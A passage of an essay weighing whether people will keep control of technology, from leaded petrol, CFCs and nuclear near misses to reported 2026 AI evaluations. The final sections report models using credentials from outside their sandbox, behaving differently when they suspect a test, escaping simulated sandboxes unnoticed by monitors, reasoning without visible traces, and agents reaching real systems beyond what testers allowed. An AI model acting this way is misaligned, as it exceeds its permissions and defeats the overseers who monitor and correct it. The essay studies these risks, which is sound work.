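In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in January 2025 building controls into AI chips that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. But governments would have to agree on who may use the controls, and chipmakers would have to install them before anyone knew they were needed.

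### AI as a normal technology

These proposals are most urgent if AI is about to change the world quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, doubt that it is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they argue that controlling it will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

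Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn those methods into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories needed decades to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had laid out their buildings around a single steam engine and had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and they think a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI.

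If they are right, the Collingridge dilemma becomes much less severe. People would see AI's effects in the first hospitals and offices to adopt it, while they could still change how others used it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but patients will not get them sooner if clinical trials take as long as before.

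Kapoor and colleagues would study how to make clinical trials faster and more efficient, so that patients benefit. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and the wish to preserve them to protect existing professions and rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 essay that control would not require drastic policy interventions, but the 2026 announcement calls for "dramatic institutional change" and much greater resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital is more resilient, for instance, if its staff can still treat patients when its computers fail. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can reform its institutions without banning anything, but keeping control would take considerably more work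 than the 2025 essay suggested.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents conduct research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is useful evidence about the agents they tested, but a weak basis for predicting what later agents will be able to do, as Pinker's failed predictions about language models show.

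Slow adoption also gives no protection from people who adopt AI immediately. A hospital needs a budget, staff training and legal advice before it can use a new AI system, but a criminal who wants to break into its records needs none of these. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why resilience matters, but the hospital then has to improve its defences at the attackers' pace.

### A superintelligence that stays subordinate

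In 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division and a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed limiting AI systems themselves. He calls his goal "humanist superintelligence" in *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, and says such AI "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". Companies would build systems that excel in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and would avoid any system with complete autonomy.

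Limiting AI systems to particular fields is the most practical part of the plan. A Go program can beat any human player but cannot hide money or copy itself to another computer, because it has no abilities outside the game. Many of the benefits Andreessen hopes for, such as cures for diseases, might come from systems that are almost as narrow.

But Suleyman defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance at all tasks, and a system confined to one field does not do that. His examples also include AI companions that lighten "the mental load of daily life". A companion that handles someone's post, money and appointments needs very general abilities. Customers will want those abilities, so a company that kept its products narrow would be under pressure to broaden them.

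Suleyman admits that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to contain or align these systems. So he is setting a requirement when he says "forever", whereas Andreessen's "always" is a forecast. A requirement is more useful, because engineers can test a system against it and hold back one that fails. But no test before release can show that a system will stay subordinate forever, so somebody would have to keep checking after release.

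Nielsen's point about obedience also applies. Particular companies, governments and customers instruct these systems, rather than humanity as a whole, and a system that is subordinate to one of them may be used against the rest. Suleyman's plan is mainly about operator control, so it would need to be combined with laws about who may operate which systems.

### The lives that caution costs

Optimists object that this caution harms people. Andreessen even calls holding back AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Delay does cause harm. For example, Kapoor and colleagues complain that people resist self-driving cars even though these are safer than human drivers.

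Delaying AI could prevent deaths as well as cause them. Suppose that AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and that a year's delay would make it slightly less likely to kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths on average than it caused if it lowered that risk by more than one in 8,000. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths immediately, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

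Andreessen can reply that the risk is zero, because he considers the idea a category error. A less confident optimist can give a better reply: delay may not lower the risk at all. A year's delay makes nobody safer if no safety research is done in that time, and a careful company that stops may lose its lead to a careless one. Anyone who argues for delay therefore has to say what people will do with the time.

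Andreessen also relies on technology's excellent record. The journalist Matthew Yglesias accepts that record, but argues in Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* (2023) that technology can be good overall without every new technology being good. For example, drug makers have become far more efficient at producing fentanyl, which few people welcome. Yglesias shares Andreessen's anger at the activists who made nuclear power uneconomic in the 1970s, but he still thinks reactors need some regulation.

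One of Yglesias's readers replied that techno-optimists accept that not all progress is good but distrust the activists and officials who would decide which progress to allow. This position is stronger than the one Yglesias attacks, and the history of nuclear power supports it. Aviation is evidence against it, because regulators made flying safer without stopping it.

Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn't always good*, adds that the optimists' favourite examples come from the past 250 years and mostly concern disputes within industrial societies. He thinks the optimists have usually been right in those disputes. But ships that could cross the Atlantic were a catastrophe for the Inca, who had no chance to stop people elsewhere from building them and did not benefit from those people's mastery of them.

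### Whether the work can be done in time

Pessimists have the opposite complaint, that people will not do the work soon enough. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She thinks rules for AI and technical work on alignment are both extremely urgent.

How urgent this work is depends on how fast AI progresses. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) describes a view that many people in AI safety now hold. They expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and then transform the world almost immediately, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams points out that each of these claims predicts both a direction of change and its speed, so someone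 can accept the direction and still expect the changes to take much longer.

The difference matters a great deal to anyone who relies on von Neumann's small decisions. If a century of progress took a decade, a safety law that took five years to write would come into force after 50 years' worth of change, and might well regulate machines that nobody used any more. At the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect, legislators could pass the same law, see where it failed and amend it several times.

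Von Neumann asked whether people could adjust fast enough, and he had no firm answer. To keep control indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the risk of losing it. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 1% every year, people have only about a 37% chance of keeping control for a century, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If their work halves the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of keeping control for a century is about 82%, and it hardly falls after that. Andreessen's claim that people will always be masters of technology could then prove true, but only because they had kept making the technology safer.

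Many pessimists want to slow AI down for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues agree that a slower pace can give people valuable time to shape a technology, but they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. That time is most useful for work that would otherwise come too late, such as testing whether an AI system accepts correction before a hospital or a power company depends on it.

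## Whether past control of technology predicts future control

History can test Andreessen's claim that people "have been" the masters of technology, but his claim that they "will always be" its masters also assumes that past control predicts future control. In the past century people made one dangerous technology steadily safer, took 96 years to get rid of another, and may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck.

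### Airliners

Flying is the best example for Andreessen's view. A passenger boarding a commercial flight had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying between 1968 and 1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Arnold Barnett, who co-wrote the research, found that the risk had halved roughly every ten years. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board among 38.7 million flights in 2025. That was a bad year by recent standards, but there was still only one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

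These gains took work, and some came very late. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, engineers began looking for a device to warn pilots of other aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986) reports that witnesses told Congress in 1971 that such equipment should be compulsory, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that the equipment was not ready. The agency's engineers later said that the technical problems had been hard and that they had taken some wrong turns. Representative Dan Glickman blamed the FAA for not pushing and the industry for not wanting to pay.

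In August 1986, a midair collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Within three weeks, the FAA announced that it would require airlines to install collision-avoidance equipment. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1987, 31 years after the Grand Canyon crash. The Los Angeles Times reported Representative James Oberstar as saying that travellers had a right to ask why "it takes a midair tragedy and loss of life" to get action.

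Control is still incomplete. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner had collision-avoidance equipment, but such equipment does not issue instructions to climb or descend that close to the ground. By Barnett's figures for 2018 to 2022, passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines and regulators know how to make flying very safe, but they have not done it everywhere.

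### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

The American chemist Thomas Midgley had a part in two of the most harmful inventions of the twentieth century. In 1921, at General Motors, he found that tetraethyl lead made engines run better. In 1928 he and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as safe refrigerants, since they did not burn or poison people. Both products were cheap and useful, but they did damage all over the world.

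Leaded petrol came into use in 1922. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. The following April the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his speech and describes the federal hearing that settled the matter a month later, where the manufacturers defended the additive. In 1926 a committee of experts found no good grounds for banning it, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead.

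Collingridge's dilemma does not explain this delay very well. He thought people fail to control a new technology because they do not yet know what it will do, but Henderson predicted both the harm and the delay when leaded petrol was three years old. Engineers also knew that alcohol would do much the same job in an engine. The companies that profited from lead paid for much of the later research on its safety, and for decades that research found little to worry about.

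The US Environmental Protection Agency set its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two of the officials who drafted it, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* how much it mattered that independent scientists took part. The catalytic converters in new cars also helped, because lead ruins them. But in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), local oil dealers and lead producers resisted, and some refineries needed new equipment. Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's speech. UNEP estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

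Drivers had complete operator control of their cars all that time, but people lacked collective steering, and the children who breathed the lead dust had no say at all. If "masters of technology" means everyone whom a technology affects, Andreessen's claim that we "have been" its masters is false of leaded petrol for most of its history.

Efforts to control CFCs went much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The manufacturers, led by DuPont, disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production in rich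 countries by 1996 and in the rest by 2010. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and the worldwide phase-out took 36. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

This supports Deutsch's motto that problems are soluble, but companies and governments needed reasons to cooperate. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Like the fine in the two-firm race, this changed the payoffs, so a country could no longer gain much by letting its rivals bear the cost. Governments also had to keep monitoring emissions. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions there then fell.

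*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a medical review, treats lead and CFCs as the same mistake because both were promising technologies adopted without enough testing. Andreessen argues that such precaution "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". That may be true of a rule that forbids anything not proven safe. But a government that had merely listened to Henderson would have kept cars and given up only a petrol additive.

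### Nuclear weapons

Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb were the first to raise the alarm about it. In June 1945 a group in Chicago led by James Franck told the US government that using the bomb without warning would start an arms race, but the government did so anyway. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. It now has about 12,000, largely because of treaties and the end of the Cold War. But New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

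Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. On at least two occasions this may have depended on one officer's judgement.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow, and its officers did not know whether war had begun. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Historians still argue about how close the captain came to firing.

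On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the launch warning. Petrov could not have started a war himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, but he spared them a decision they would have had to make within minutes.

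Both were failures of operator control. In 1962 the leaders in Moscow could not direct their submarine, and in 1983 a machine gave its operators false information. Governments did make improvements. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and the United States fitted many of its weapons with locks that need a code, although some commanders feared that the locks would fail in a war. Still, control that depends on who is on duty is fragile, and 81 years have not made it secure.

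### Was it a failure to refuse nuclear power?

Andreessen considers the refusal of nuclear power a catastrophic mistake and says its opponents invented the Precautionary Principle to stop it. Historians usually trace the principle to West German clean-air laws of the early 1970s, so he is probably wrong about its origin. He has a better case that the refusal did harm. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal, whose smoke kills people even when plants run normally.

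In the United States, local campaigners and critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists raised the alarm. In 1971 the Union questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The industry and the Atomic Energy Commission resisted, but regulators tightened the rules and costs rose. Electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the boom was ending before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. France, which had little coal or oil of its own, built more than 50 reactors in about 20 years.

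The Australian economist Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen chose the wrong example. In his reply to the manifesto, he pointed out that the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar power a year, almost as much as all its nuclear plants could produce, and that markets were driving most of this growth after generous early help from governments. Solar power makes the refusal of nuclear power less damaging from now on, but it can't undo past deaths from coal smoke, such as those in 1985.

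But even a terrible decision about a technology can be an exercise of mastery over it. In November 1978, for example, Austrian voters rejected a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf that had already been built and paid for. The vote was 50.5% to 49.5%, and the plant never opened. Whether or not the voters were wise, they collectively controlled the technology. People who could never refuse a technology would not be its masters, however much they enjoyed it.

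The American case is less clear because there was no single decision. Utilities cancelled their plants one by one, for reasons ranging from interest rates to lawsuits. Andreessen could fairly call that drift, and a society that abandons a technology through drift has no more control than one that adopts it that way.

He says Americans can still build the plants whenever they choose, but he overlooks how skills decay. A Georgia utility finished two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate, partly because American companies were out of practice at building reactors. Adopting a technology later costs more if nobody keeps up the ability to build it.

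### Eighty years without a disaster

The five cases give some support to "have been", at least for people who could wait. "Will always be" is harder to support with any record, because past control of technology does not necessarily predict future control. Andreessen's firm gives a similar caution about its investments in a routine legal notice at the foot of the manifesto's web page, which says that past results are "not necessarily indicative of future results".

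A good record is still evidence, and in the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to measure its strength. Applied to a disaster such as nuclear war, his method assumes that the disaster has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we look at the record. Statisticians call the second assumption a *uniform prior*.

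For a given *p*, the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* safe years followed by *m* more is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1), by the same calculation. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance of *m* more safe years once *n* have passed:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years. With *n* = 80, the chance of one more safe year is 81/82, or almost 99%. The chance of 80 more is 81/161, about one half. The chance of 1,000 more is about 7%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the period gets longer. On these assumptions, the record is strong evidence that next year will be safe, but almost no evidence that nuclear weapons will never be used in war again.

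The uniform prior is open to dispute, however, because it treats a yearly risk of 90% as just as plausible at the outset as a risk of 1%. Few people would have believed that even in 1945. Someone who was sure from the start that the yearly risk was at most 1%, and thought all values up to that equally likely, would put the chance of 80 more safe years at 72%.

The uniform prior also gives no weight to the risk being exactly zero. If Andreessen began with a 10% belief that disaster was impossible, and spread the other 90% evenly as before, 80 safe years would raise that belief to 90%. He could then be fairly confident about "always". But most of that confidence would come from his initial belief, since no number of safe years could produce it in someone who began sure that there was some risk. For nuclear war, the events of 1962 and 1983 make zero risk very hard to believe.

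Near misses also allow a different estimate. If there were two in 80 years, and each had a 10% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is about 0.25% and the chance of 80 more years without war is 82%. At 50% each, the chance of avoiding war for 80 more years falls to 37%. Nobody knows these percentages, or how many other near misses remain secret, but this estimate takes into account how close those 80 years came to war, while Laplace's formula uses only the number of years without one.

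The assumption of a constant risk is a bigger problem. The risk of flying has fallen by about 7% a year because people kept working on it, so the formula would overestimate that risk. It can also underestimate risk. Bertrand Russell, one of the manifesto's patron saints, wrote of a chicken that a farmer fed every day of its life and then killed. The chicken's mistake was to assume that the farmer's reasons for feeding it would stay the same.

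### What survivors can learn from surviving

Humanity's survival so far may be weak evidence that past dangers were small. If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this argument for natural catastrophes. In their example, an enormous volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 100 such planets, the volcano would erupt on 50 and leave survivors on five, while the other 50 would have no eruption. People would therefore be alive on 55 planets, and only five of those, or one in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody alive would have one in their past. For disasters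 of that kind, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He accepts that survivors of a given danger will tend to find fewer disasters in their past than one would expect from the level of danger. But their long survival is itself evidence that the danger was low. He argues that the two effects cancel out, so people can treat the frequency of disasters in a long record as a roughly accurate guide to the danger.

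This is easier to see with two imaginary groups of a million planets each. On violent planets, the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and on calm planets it is one in 11. As before, each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. After 11 periods, about 540 violent planets and 38,600 calm planets have survivors who find exactly one eruption in their past. Someone who finds such a record should be almost 99% confident of living on a calm planet, because violent planets rarely last long enough for anyone to examine the record.

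Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so she clearly learns something when she sees it survive. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes. The only difference is that one knows "I am the Martian" and the other knows "I am the human", and neither fact bears on how often volcanoes erupt.

Thomas admits that one step will be controversial. The number of people who ever live depends on whether disasters happen, and philosophers disagree about how someone should reason before knowing which of those people they are. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chance should not require resolving this disagreement. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could estimate the bias of a coin without first asking how many people would exist if it landed heads.

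If Thomas is right, Andreessen may count humanity's survival as evidence, but its support for his view is limited because Thomas's examples also assume a constant risk. Homo sapiens has lasted about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours. But nuclear weapons have existed for only the last 81 of those years. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history generally provides little information about dangers that people create.

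### Whether AI is one more tool

Anyone applying this history to AI must first decide which earlier things AI resembles. Von Neumann took comfort from humanity's record, and Nielsen agrees that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates. He writes that he would probably leave the worry to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. But he expects superintelligence to create such problems faster, and the past record is a poor guide to how people will cope at that pace.

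The earlier successes also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Regulators made flying safer by studying crashes, none of which threatened the rest of the world. Governments had 13 years after the first warning to agree on controlling CFCs, and the damage CFCs did in that time is slowly healing. The delay in banning lead killed a great many people, but governments were still able to ban it.

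Much of today's AI meets these conditions. If a hospital's software misreads scans, doctors can find the errors and the hospital can stop using the software. The history of aviation is a fair guide to what patience and regulation can achieve with such systems, but it is much less useful for a system that could act against the people trying to correct it.

Laplace's formula also works with technologies instead of years. If people have kept the ability to stop each of 1,000 earlier technologies, and AI is the next, the chance that they will keep it again is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. If AI that can outplan people is the first of its kind, then *n* is zero and the chance is one half. That figure contains no information about AI, because it is the average of the uniform prior. Anyone who treats AI as the first of its kind therefore has to look at how AI systems behave when people try to direct, correct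 and stop them.

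## What AI systems and their makers show in 2026

AI companies and independent testers published a great deal in 2026 about how AI systems behave when people try to direct, correct and stop them. Much of it cannot settle the argument between an optimist, who expects people to keep control of AI, and a pessimist, who expects them to lose it, because both would have predicted it. The most useful evidence is whatever one of them would have found surprising. If a reader starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right, a result to which the optimist would have given a 90% chance and the pessimist 80% raises the optimist's chance of being right only to 53%. A result to which they would have given 60% and 20% raises it to 75%.

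### Better behaviour in tests

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tests new models in a *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to keep them away from other systems. For one test, its researchers deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, from June, used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, from November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026).

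As an optimist would expect, engineers noticed a fault and made it about 12 times rarer in five months, much as airlines and regulators kept reducing the risk of flying. Nearly all the improvement came in the first three months, since Claude Opus 5.5, from September, already scored 3.3%.

A rate of 3.1% is still high for a machine that works on a large scale. If one ordinary task in 10,000 gives an agent a similar opportunity, and people give such agents a million tasks a day, there would be 100 opportunities and about three breaches a day. With Mythos 5, there would have been 39 breaches a day.

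But a pessimist would also expect the score to improve, because companies train their models to do well in tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is good news on either view, but until researchers know why it happened, it is weak evidence for one view over the other.

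### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being tested. A model that can detect tests may behave quite differently outside them.

Anthropic also uses a narrower measure, which counts only the test conversations in which signs inside the model suggest that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, rather than just considering the possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether these choices made the model behave better or worse, or by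 how much.

The missing information could greatly change what the sandbox result means. If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test, all the breaches happened in scenarios where it didn't suspect one. It would have misbehaved in 78% of those scenarios if it suspected a test 96% of the time, but in only 5.4% if it suspected one 43% of the time. A company would respond very differently to these two rates, though both are worst cases that combine figures from different tests.

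A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real life, because it may take risks it would avoid if it believed real people could get hurt. Optimists and pessimists would both expect clever machines to notice tests, so they differ mainly about how noticing affects behavior, which nobody has measured well.

AISI's results on monitoring are more troubling. Companies commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. The written reasoning is less informative if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take six minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

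AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, running without its usual safeguards, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. So about one run in six ended in an unnoticed escape, even with the refusals. A newer model, whose maker AISI did not name, succeeded in 32% of its attempts, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

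This test measured what models can do on request, while Anthropic's 3.1% measured what they do unasked. The refusals are also a mixed sign for operator control. A model that refuses a dangerous order is safer when a criminal is using it, but it also does not always do what its operator says.

The decline in monitoring distinguishes the two views more clearly than any other test result. In May 2026 AISI predicted that the means of overseeing AI would probably weaken unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This would have surprised an optimist who thinks that better machines come with better controls. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and companies could train models to reason more openly, but the trend gives no sign that this will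 happen without work on their part.

### Agents outside their test environments

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and reached real outside systems, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describe.

Such cases are very rare by Anthropic's count. It searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents, with no others as serious. But one of the four happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A delay of seven months is too long for people to correct a machine in time.

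People also made mistakes. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. An optimist can therefore treat the incidents as ordinary accidents with an ordinary remedy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic made much the same argument in a letter to Congress, saying that the cause was the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

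The agents were pursuing a task their testers had given them, in a place where the testers did not want them to, and they did not need goals of their own to do this. This is closer to Samuel's subsidiary intentions than to the power-seeking that the argument for loss of control predicts, but it also makes Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster look weak. AISI (2026) concluded that an incident in its own testing was serious even though it caused no real-world harm.

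Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, thinks the public drew the wrong lesson, and told Lehmann in October that the debate was "a real clown show". He calls it nonsense that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, though he thinks agents are different. He wants people to focus on near-term dangers such as cyberattacks and on who pays when a product does harm.

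Kaplan is probably right about resentful machines, but the argument that AI might seek power does not depend on resentment. His exception for agents matters more than his joke about dogs, since companies are increasingly selling agents. If his preferred remedies work, they would also help with loss of control, because a firm that had to pay for every break-in by its agents would have had a reason to find out what they were doing long before August.

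Andrew Sharp, a writer and podcaster who calls himself a relative outsider to technology, goes further. In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), he describes leading AI researchers as "zealous ideologues with high IQs" who amplify every piece of evidence for their fears. He thinks safety organisations made the OpenAI incident sound too dramatic, and points out that it did very little damage. He can imagine agents spreading across the internet like a weed, but he doubts they will have harmful designs of their own and thinks people will probably be able to respond.

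Sharp's best points are about particular disasters. Several people have to act before a nuclear missile can be launched, biological weapons are very hard to make, and large banks keep backups disconnected from any network. These are good examples of people designing control into a system before they need it. They are less reassuring about systems less carefully protected than missiles, such as the ordinary computers that make up most of the internet.

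He also attacks Amodei's record. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, but its later release did no great harm. False alarms like this are a reason to discount the next warning, just as Pinker's mistaken doubts about language models are a reason to discount his next doubts.

Amodei gave a specific warning in September 2026, writing that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If no such attack happens by September 2027, that would not refute him, because he was describing what agents could do if companies failed to add safeguards. But Sharp would find it very hard to explain away an attack on that scale.

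### Why METR judged the risk low

The incidents made Anthropic less confident. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low for earlier models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then reviewed the company's reasoning.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

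The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to stop them from publishing, though it removed nothing. But that report included examples missing from the public version, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

This verdict of low risk still counts against the optimist. If people control AI because they build it, as Andreessen argues, an independent reviewer should have been able to attribute the low risk to how they built it. METR instead attributed it to the systems' limited abilities, which the companies are spending enormous sums to expand.

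How long this reassurance lasts depends on how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI now helps with the research. METR had far more access than before, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the two organisations about how fast the models are improving.

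METR's reviewers again agreed, in a companion piece titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities had also become harder to measure. A low risk rating based on a model's limited abilities remains useful only if those abilities can be measured well.

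METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

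An optimist can take the 88% as evidence that engineers still control how AI develops. A pessimist will point out that the other 12% needed no human, and will ask what the figure was a year earlier. The 88% would also include both an engineer who decides what a program is for, and so has a good deal of control over it, and one who fixes a typing error and approves the rest, and so has very little. In an interview published in late November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, which makes the October figure less reassuring. Tracking the percentage over the next two years could show which view is right, which a single figure cannot do.

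### Coxon's resignation

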